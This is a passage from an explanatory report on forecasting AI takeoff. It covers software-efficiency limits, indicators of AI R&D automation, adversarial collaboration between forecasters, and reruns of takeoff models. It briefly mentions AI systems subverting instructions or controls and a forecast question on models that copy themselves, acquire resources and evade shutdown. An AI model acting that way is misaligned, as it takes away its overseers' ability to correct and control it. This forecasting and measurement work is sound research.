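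Cunningham and colleagues' threshold concerns whether progress can sustain itself, and a doubled pace doesn't show that it can. The number of people and the amount of compute are still growing, and a quick series of apple-picking jumps could also double the pace. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### How far software could improve

Even if AI automates all research, progress ends when software can't get any better. Using the human brain as a benchmark, Forethought estimates that training could become another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI automates all research.

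A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28, which would make the AI's learning four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Both numbers are uncertain, so the range is two to six orders of magnitude. Forethought then lists ways learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

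| Source of improvement over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better-quality material | 3–300 |
| No need to meet the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10 |

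Multiplying the factors together gives about four orders of magnitude with the low figures and about 14 with the high ones. Forethought thinks 14 is too high and that some of the factors may overlap, so it lowers the upper figure to 10. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude from the comparison with people gives a total of 6 to 16.

Most of these factors are guesses, as Forethought says. The largest relies on a rule from language models that compute is best used by training on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. Forethought counts the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assumes one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10^9. By that rule, the brain would need two million times more data than it gets. If people take in a thousand pieces of data per second, the shortage is only two-thousandfold, and the rule may not apply to brains at all.

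Forethought's estimate also depends on how it combines the factors. If the factors varied independently, they would rarely all be low or all be high. If each were also equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, the improvement over human learning would have a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's four to ten. But if the factors overlap a lot, even the range of 6.6 to 11.2 is too high.

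Known efficiency gains are far smaller than these numbers. Forethought cites a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and knows of no much larger gain over any period, while even the low end of its range is a millionfold. The range could still be right, since people have studied language models for only a short time. But the brain comparison shows at most that such efficiency is possible, not that researchers could achieve it with a fixed stock of chips.

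### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it. They expect none of the indicators to be reliable on its own.

| Indicator | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks, and randomised comparisons with people | Which tasks AI could take over |
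| Staff surveys | How much faster staff believe they work |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do |
| Number of researchers, use of compute, and capital's share of research spending | How much research depends on people |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI has permission to do | How much authority AI has |
| Reviews of missed errors, and incidents in which AI subverts instructions or controls | Whether oversight works |

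Records of how researchers spend their time would be the most useful data on the limit from human work, because they would also help to estimate σ. In Kwa's model, an eightfold increase in code implies a σ of 0.5 if researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, 1 if they still spend half, and 2 if they spend 83%. Companies could collect these records with time-tracking software, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest outside organisations could build.

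Outsiders could start by estimating staff numbers and compute use from public sources. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report more sensitive figures, such as capital's share of spending, to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. In the paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues add two signs that an explosion may be starting: the share of research contributions that AI produces, and the pace of algorithmic efficiency gains.

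No indicator would show in advance where the ceiling on software efficiency is. Efficiency gains would shrink relative to research effort as software approached the ceiling, but they would also shrink if researchers had only run out of easy ideas and large improvements remained.

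## Structured adversarial collaboration between forecasters

Two forecasters who disagree can read the same new measurement and each become more confident in their own view. Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having them decide together, before any results arrive, which results would change their minds and by how much. In science, opposing researchers jointly design decisive tests, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Forecasters can't run an experiment on a takeoff that hasn't happened yet, so they use questions about the next few years instead.

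The method has five steps:

1. Organisers recruit people who disagree strongly about one main question.
2. The participants agree on definitions, so that nobody can reinterpret the question later.
3. They propose questions that will have an answer much sooner and that might divide them.
4. Each participant forecasts the main question as things stand, the chance of each answer to a shorter-term question, and the main question again on the assumption that each answer turns out to be true.
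5. The organisers rank the shorter-term questions by how far the answers should move people's forecasts, or bring them together.

### A test that divides two forecasters

Suppose forecasters A and B disagree about whether AI progress will speed up at least threefold. They agree on a test of whether compute limits research, such as a trial that randomly assigns compute budgets to research teams. They count the result as positive if extra labour speeds up research a lot without extra compute.

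| Forecast | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration, as things stand | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Positive test result | 60% | 20% | |
| Threefold acceleration after a positive result | 55% | 17% | 38 points |
| Threefold acceleration after a negative result | 17.5% | 2% | 15.5 points |

Each person's current forecast must equal the average of their forecasts after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. A gives a positive result a 60% chance, and would forecast 55% after a positive result and 17.5% after a negative one. The weighted average is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 40%, which matches A's current forecast.

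The expected gap after the test depends on the probability of a positive result, which A and B also disagree about. One solution is to take the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of their product). A's odds are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 0.25 to 1, so the mean is about 0.61 to 1, or a probability of 38%. The expected gap is then 0.38 × 38 + 0.62 × 15.5, or about 24 points. The test should therefore narrow the 35-point gap by about 11 points on average. A negative result would account for all of that reduction, because a positive result would widen the gap to 38 points.

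A test can be expected to narrow the gap between A's and B's forecasts only if they assign different probabilities to a positive result. If they assign the same probability, each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by that probability, average out to that person's current forecast. The gaps between A and B therefore average out to the current gap, or to more if one of the results would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. This is true even if the result would change both of their minds.

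### Putting a value on a question

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better forecasts, used this way of averaging odds in a 2023 study of AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the study and give two formulas for the value of a question. Both use a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

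D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This measure accounts for ratios as well as differences, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues chose it because many participants gave very low probabilities.

Call the main event U and a positive test result C, and write P(U|C) for the probability of U if C happens. The *value of information* is how far one person expects to move:

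P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

A question has the highest possible value if it would reveal for certain whether U happens. Rosenberg and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of that maximum. This percentage is closely related to the Sobol index for a yes-or-no outcome, but it measures uncertainty with logarithms instead of variance. In the example, the test's value is 11% of the maximum for A and 15% for B.

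The *value of discrimination* is how much closer a test is expected to bring two people's forecasts. It equals their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after the test, where disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a) and a and b are their forecasts of U. With base-10 logarithms, A and B's disagreement is 0.39 now and would fall to 0.29 after a positive result or 0.16 after a negative one. A positive result would narrow the gap on this measure even though it would widen it in percentage points, because B's forecast would more than triple while A's would rise by less than half. The expected disagreement after the test is 0.21, 46% less than now.

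The test would therefore remove almost half of the disagreement between A and B, but no more than 15% of either person's uncertainty about whether progress will accelerate.

Rosenberg and colleagues also combine one side's probability for the test result with the other side's conditional forecasts to calculate how much the first side expects the second to learn. A expects B to learn about twice as much as B expects to, because A thinks the result that would surprise B is three times as likely as B thinks it is. When these two expectations are far apart, the two sides have something to bet on.

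### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The 2023 study was about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It shows how the method works with real people, but it provides no direct evidence about takeoff speed because it didn't cover the returns to software research or any other takeoff parameter.

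The institute had already tried a looser format in 2022, a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters explained their forecasts to one another. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Critics suggested that the participants hadn't engaged enough, or that nobody had argued the case for AI risk well.

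For the 2023 study, the institute chose people because they disagreed and gave them more help. In the tournament, the sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The institute expected the concerned participants to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
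|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Over eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four questions for forecasts that took about an hour.

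The two groups hardly converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, which was happening regardless of the study in the months after GPT-4 came out. At the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

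### The best questions they found

The best short-term question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its quick and longer versions together.

In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. These estimates would rise to 0.22% and 30.5% if METR found these abilities, and fall to 0.196% and 19.4% if it didn't. Averaging their odds gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, and their expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. In percentage points, the gap should fall from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The report gives 21.48, which is the original gap in points reduced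 by 5.35%.) As in the example with A and B, all the narrowing in points comes from the negative result, because the concerned participant would become less worried after years without these abilities appearing, while the sceptic would hardly move.

One question close to the subject of takeoff asked whether, by 2030, the compute needed for state-of-the-art performance on a major benchmark would fall 100-fold within a single month. Most participants in both groups took such a drop as a sign that AI could improve itself. The concerned group's median was 15% and the sceptics' was 2%. Learning the answer would remove only about 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement about catastrophe, but it might resolve much more of a disagreement about takeoff speed.

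The most informative long-term question was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. For the concerned group, the question scored 8.9% of the maximum for informativeness, far more than any question that resolves by 2030. Yet learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. Participants disagreed, even within their own groups, about whether such growth would be good or bad news. It might show that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people can control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

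Another question would have driven the two sides even further apart. It asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The answer mattered a lot to the concerned group and not at all to most of the sceptics. Both sides thought such a change of mind unlikely, so the most probable result was that the concerned participants would become slightly more worried, the sceptics would not move, and the median pair's disagreement would grow by about 10%.

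The study can't show how much of the gap short-term questions could explain altogether, because it didn't collect forecasts conditional on the answers to several questions at once. Two questions that each remove 5% of the disagreement might together remove 10%, barely more than 5% if they measure nearly the same thing, or much more if only the combination is alarming.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. The two groups gave similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A question that ends in 2100 makes this difference in timing look like a huge disagreement about whether the outcome will ever happen. Takeoff questions with a fixed deadline have the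 same problem.

### A pilot on faster AI research

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, on a subject much closer to takeoff. Like an adversarial collaboration, it involved defining terms and collecting conditional forecasts, but the participants did not search for cruxes together.

The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines hardware with algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The pilot's definition allows a team about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the larger amount of compute. Under this definition,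 an imaginary panel of experts uses economic value to judge when two very different models are equally capable.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training run were the most likely source of any acceleration, and that a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

These figures are compatible with Forethought's estimate of a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, because Forethought's simulation starts after AI has taken over all AI research, while METR's forecasters also had to allow for the possibility that this wouldn't happen in time. For example, someone certain of an explosive takeoff in 2031 should give METR's question a very low probability.

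METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached various milestones.

- **Day-long tasks.** If AI beat human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, neither group would learn much, because many participants already expected it to happen by 2027.
- **Month-long projects.** If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%.
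- **Expert consensus.** If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

If AI matches people on month-long projects, the gap between the two groups' forecasts would shrink from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do this "resolves most of their disagreement", but it reports conditional forecasts only for success. Suppose we treat each median as one person's forecast and assume both groups give success a 20% chance. Their forecasts after a failure would then have to be about 19.9% and 5.5%, so the gap would grow to more than 14 points, and the expected gap would stay at 12. We should expect the result to narrow the gap only if the two groups disagree about how likely AI is to succeed. To find out whether they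 do, we would need each group's probability of success.

The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. One reason, the written explanations suggest, is that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. So the two groups were partly forecasting different events, despite the careful definition.

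### How the forecasts have fared

METR's main question is still open, because the two-year period must end before 2029 and so can start as late as January 2027. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before can't settle it, because that finding covers one company, uses a different measure, and compares recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025 rather than with 2018–2024. A doubled pace is close to what a yes would require, but not enough. Progress at twice the 2018–2024 pace in 2027 and four times that pace in 2028 would be enough.

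In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the superforecasters' date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five. This is some reason to give the experts more weight on the speed of AI progress, but it is only one question. The two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI, and we can't use results on the questions where they agreed to decide which group to trust about the long term.

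Most of the 2023 study's questions won't resolve until 2030. Even then we will learn only who was right about AI in 2030, and it isn't obvious how much that should count for a forecast about 2100. Takeoff is easier to study this way, because its main question could be answered within a few years.

### Why people didn't move

There are some dull explanations for the lack of convergence in 2023, and they deserve more attention than they usually get.

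The organisers chose people because they disagreed. This is sensible for finding cruxes, but it means we can't infer anything from the size of the gap about AI researchers or forecasters in general. People chosen this way are also less likely to change their minds than people with moderate views. With 11 people on each side, chance affects which questions rank highest. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants, a few questions stayed near the top for the concerned group, but most of the sceptics' ranking looked like noise. METR's groups were smaller still, and only one of its eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

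Tiredness may have mattered too. A participant in the 2022 tournament reported that people posted less as it went on. In 2023, the concerned participants spent well under half as much time as the sceptics, and most of the forecasts took ten minutes or less. Quick answers weren't always stable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second much worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median risk of catastrophe after such disasters was 37%, above its usual 25%. When the group spent an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below the usual figure.

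This makes it hard to trust any single conditional forecast, and a question's value is calculated entirely from such forecasts. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers had started paying attention.

A forecaster who starts with a low probability can't consistently expect to raise it much. A sceptic at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. So if sceptics expect to change their minds only a little, that isn't evidence that they are stubborn.

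After these allowances, a deeper disagreement probably remains. The sceptics tended to think that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted, whereas the concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Each side's most informative short-term question was whether people who think like them would change their minds. Tests of AI abilities will not settle which of these ways of reasoning to start from.

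Takeoff forecasters are similarly divided. Some are willing to extrapolate the standard equation through many doublings, while others distrust any equation that far outside the range of past data. An accurate measurement of r would change the first group's views a lot and the second group's much less.

Experience from other fields suggests more modest hopes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary project, but serious conflicts were rare and most rated the results highly. They seldom gave up their original theories, and more often learned under which conditions each side was right. These findings are probably too favorable, since Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard only from those whose projects were published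 or nearly finished.

### What a collaboration on takeoff models would need

Modellers already criticise one another's work in public, but they don't have to say in advance what result would change their minds. An adversarial collaboration would require this. It would also reveal disagreements that sensitivity analysis misses, such as when one camp is nearly sure that r is above 1 and another is nearly sure it is below 1. Suppose the two camps agree on how to measure r, and camp X gives a 95% chance that the result will be above 1 while camp Y gives 5%. Both would put the chance of accelerating progress at 90% after a result above 1 and at 5% after a result below it, so their current forecasts are about 86% and 9%. After the measurement they would agree completely, whatever it showed, even though X would expect it to remove only about 22% of its uncertainty and Y about 34%.

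An adversarial collaboration on AI takeoff should include people who built the competing models, and someone neutral should run the analysis, as happened in at least one of the collaborations that Isch and colleagues studied. The main question should be about what happens after a milestone rather than by a fixed date, such as how much algorithmic efficiency improves in the year after AI can do all the work of a leading company's researchers. People who disagree about when that will happen could then still compare their views on what follows.

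Modellers can calculate how a result would affect their forecasts, whereas participants in the earlier studies had to guess. They could write down how each result would change their inputs and run their models again. The resulting forecasts would be consistent, and other people could check them. Each modeller should still give a separate personal forecast, since few fully believe their own equations. A large gap between the personal forecast and the model's would be worth discussing.

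*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model moved the median date for fully automated coding by about three to five years, and changed the modellers' views more than new evidence had. So the list of possible cruxes should include changes to the equations, such as adding a minimum cycle time, as well as measurements.

The obvious measurements to start with would be trials of how well labour replaces compute. Chan and colleagues propose indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that could also be used if companies release the figures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. A survey can collect forecasts on such questions from many more people than an adversarial collaboration can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one wave of a regular panel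 on this subject. But a large panel can't easily negotiate definitions or work out why two particular people disagree.

The organisers should ask participants what they would forecast after a negative result as well as a positive one, and after pairs of results together. Finding either high returns to software research or a weak compute bottleneck might change a forecast little, but finding both might imply a very fast takeoff. Most of the questions should resolve within a year. The participants could then forecast again, and the organisers could check whether the forecasts had changed as much as the participants said they would.

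## Published reviews, comparisons and re-runs of models

Takeoff modellers rarely agree with their opponents on tests, but they review and rebuild one another's models and rerun old ones with new data. This work can show whether a disagreement disappears when both sides use the same inputs, or whether one side's view can't be expressed in the other side's model.

### A map of the argument without numbers

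Before Davidson's 2023 model, a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk tried to draw the whole debate as a diagram. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part on takeoff. Each box is a disputed claim, and an arrow between two boxes means that whether one claim is true affects the probability of the other.

In this map, software alone can cause an intelligence explosion after AI reaches human level if improvements don't get much harder to find, if no limit lies barely above the human level, and if progress depends on earlier gains in intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. These conditions are early versions of today's disputes about returns to software research, the ceiling on software efficiency, and compute and cycle times. The project summarised four positions:

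| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | Robin Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around human level, without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no slower doublings first | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
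| Many comparably powerful AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main disagreement depends on who is arguing. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about whether a jump will come before it, while Christiano and Hanson disagree about whether there will be an explosion at all. Whether someone expects an explosion is also a poor guide to how long people would have to react, since Hanson expects no explosion but does expect an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

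The map was hard to turn into forecasts. For example, the chance of a sudden jump depended on how many breakthroughs remained, but the project had no settled definition of a breakthrough. Davidson's model used effective compute instead, which people can at least estimate.

### Davidson's model with newer inputs

With Davidson's original settings, the 2023 model gives full automation of the economy in about 2040. In 2025 John Crox reran it with figures from Epoch AI. Epoch had data on what really happened between 2020 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

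Crox changed two inputs. The first was the growth of effective compute, which had been about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. The second was the compute required for full automation, which Crox lowered from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Crox got this figure by guessing that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then applying Davidson's figures for how much more compute each further step of automation needs. The table shows when the economy is fully automated with each combination of inputs.

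| | Original requirement | Lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows at the original rate | About 2040 | 2032 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement brings full automation forward by about eight years if Crox changes it first and six if Crox changes it second. Faster growth brings it forward by about five years if changed first and three if changed second. Averaged over the two orders, the requirement accounts for roughly seven of the eleven years, but it is the less well supported change. The growth rate comes from data, whereas Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible for current automation and found the number hard to ground in evidence. The calculation also assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do shows how far AI is from doing every other job.

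Crox's headline date was 2030, the average of three scenarios. The scenarios came from spreadsheets that leave out the feedback loops in Davidson's model, with some of the speed-up from AI added by hand, so 2030 is not strictly a result of that model.

The guess about automation has held up well so far. In Crox's central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research and development by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's figure for work that AI completed with only high-level supervision reached 26% by August. The two measures differ, though, and Anthropic is only one company.

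In the rerun, algorithmic efficiency improves by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. This figure deserves less trust than the dates. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their models handle the period after full automation well.

### A reviewer whose forecast did not fit

*GATE* is Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI to make the average household as well off as possible over time. The money for AI buys chips, hardware research and software research. By default, automating every task takes 10^36.5 operations of effective compute, about 11 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start of 2025. Automation happens over roughly the last six of those orders of magnitude.

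Epoch AI reports that in its simulations the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres and about half of what the world pays its workers in a year. The figure is so large because full automation would capture much of that pay, and the planner treats full automation as certain. With an optional setting that makes it uncertain, investment and growth rise more slowly. The $25 trillion is therefore better read as an estimate of how much would be worth investing if full automation were certain than as a forecast of what investors will do.

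Epoch AI published outside reviews of the model, including one it commissioned from Ben Golub and one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Golub considers the model's greatest strength to be the way it joins AI engineering to the economics of growth. Greenblatt is much more critical, objecting that the model's assumptions are "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", whether AI works faster than people or better.

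The equations in Epoch AI's documentation largely support the objection. They have almost the same form as the standard equation:

growth rate of software = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency, I is spending on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. In the standard equation, better software directly supplies more research labour, whereas in GATE it speeds up research only if it makes the economy rich enough to spend more on research. So in GATE, software would improve no faster if a company's AI could do all of its research but no other job. GATE also measures AI labour in human workers, so a system far better than any person counts only as a larger number of ordinary workers.

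Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, also couldn't tell how the model handles software approaching its limits. According to the documentation, the model multiplies growth by a factor that falls steadily to zero as software nears those limits.

In the review, Greenblatt ran the scenario that Epoch AI's website labels as the 95th percentile and found it much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median forecast. Greenblatt suspected that no choice of inputs would close the gap, though technical problems with the website made this hard to check.

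Epoch AI doesn't seem to have replied to the review point by point. It does say in its documentation that the results aren't its own forecasts, and that GATE is more reliable about the general pattern of automation than about quantities. These caveats are a reasonable defence of GATE as a model of investment, but they give no reason to use GATE to estimate how fast AI would improve after it takes over AI research.

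### Parameters or framework?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, met a similar objection. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Critics of the accompanying forecasts complained that the most important assumptions were in appendices. One argued that debating input ranges had become less useful than testing basic assumptions, such as whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, because those assumptions largely determine the conclusion.

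Eli Lifland, a co-author, sympathised and admitted feeling much the same about GATE, but denied that the forecasts assumed a software explosion. A substantial share of the simulations contained none, the 90th percentile for superintelligence fell after 2100, and critics could enter their own numbers and get a probability below 50%.

Under Greenblatt's test, critics disagree with a model's parameters if they can reproduce their own forecast by changing its inputs, and with its framework if they can't. For example, a critic who thinks ideas get harder to find very quickly can express this in the AI Futures Project's models. But the models convert research ability into general ability by what the project itself calls a very rough rule, so changing the inputs can't express the view that superhuman AI researchers would still need years of data from hospitals, courts and factories to master other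 jobs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, leaned towards the critics' view in December 2025. He wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular inputs, and that he expected little such evidence in the following year.

### Why coding automation moved by up to five years

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the AI 2027 models. It has three stages:

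1. AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, and adjusts it for growth in compute and staff and for the help that AI gives to research.
2. AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher. The speed depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how short the company is of compute for experiments.
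3. AI does all the research and improves until it reaches superintelligence. The model defines this as a lead over the best people that is twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

With Lifland's inputs, the typical date for automated coding moved about five years, from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The gap shrinks to 3.25 years if the old model uses steady exponential growth in the time horizon instead of accelerating growth. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year gap as follows.

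| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | About 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of these five years came directly from new data, which showed that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than Lifland's inputs implied. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much partly automated research would help.

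Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as the old model assumed.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland's personal forecast was 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland also forecast a later date for automated coding than the model did, to allow for unknown errors in the model and shortages of data.

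### Thirty-three inputs or eight

A model this detailed is hard to check by reading. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa rebuilt it in about 15 hours with eight parameters instead of 33. One of the original inputs sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this input could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks nobody can estimate it well because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

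Kwa's version drops the time horizon and research taste, and adds the share of research tasks that AI can do, f, to the standard equation:

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are the elasticities of research output with respect to labour and compute. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve but never quite reaches 1. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

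Automation contributes less to this result than one might expect. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies labour by 100, but with α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, this makes software improve only about 2.6 times as fast. Growth in compute accounts for most of the rest, so we can learn little from the result about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

The rebuild also shows which differences in form matter. The AI Futures Model uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87 between research labour and compute, and Kwa uses 1. Lifland prefers the lower figure because an elasticity of 1 implies that infinite compute would bring infinite progress even with fixed labour. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, and points out that the choice hardly affects the results because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant years. Higher values of β,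 or a slower rise of f with effective compute, delay 99% automation the most.

Kwa concludes that the original model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. That is true of the dates, but the two models aren't independent, because Kwa took many of the simple model's values from earlier timelines models and from asking around. Kwa also says the simple model doesn't forecast takeoff, because it doesn't separately represent the research taste that would drive progress after coding is automated.

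### Revisions in April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since, and its explanations let readers distinguish revisions due to new evidence from those due to new methods or changes of mind.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the same method but moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and results for three new models continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

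After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold at which AI could automate coding, from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing year-long tasks at that rate. This was a judgement that no measurement required. It removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or about six months at four months per doubling, so perhaps a third to a half of Kokotajlo's revision came from this change.

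In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but their forecast dates barely moved. They conceded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to automated coding, including the one Kwa had criticised, and added two alternatives: AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers.

The speed-up method is simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, would put it in November 2027.

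All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo, but the same person had guessed the inputs to each. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing numbers, though they acknowledge they may still have favoured their existing views.

The August version also simulates the training of the leading model, and the resulting delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

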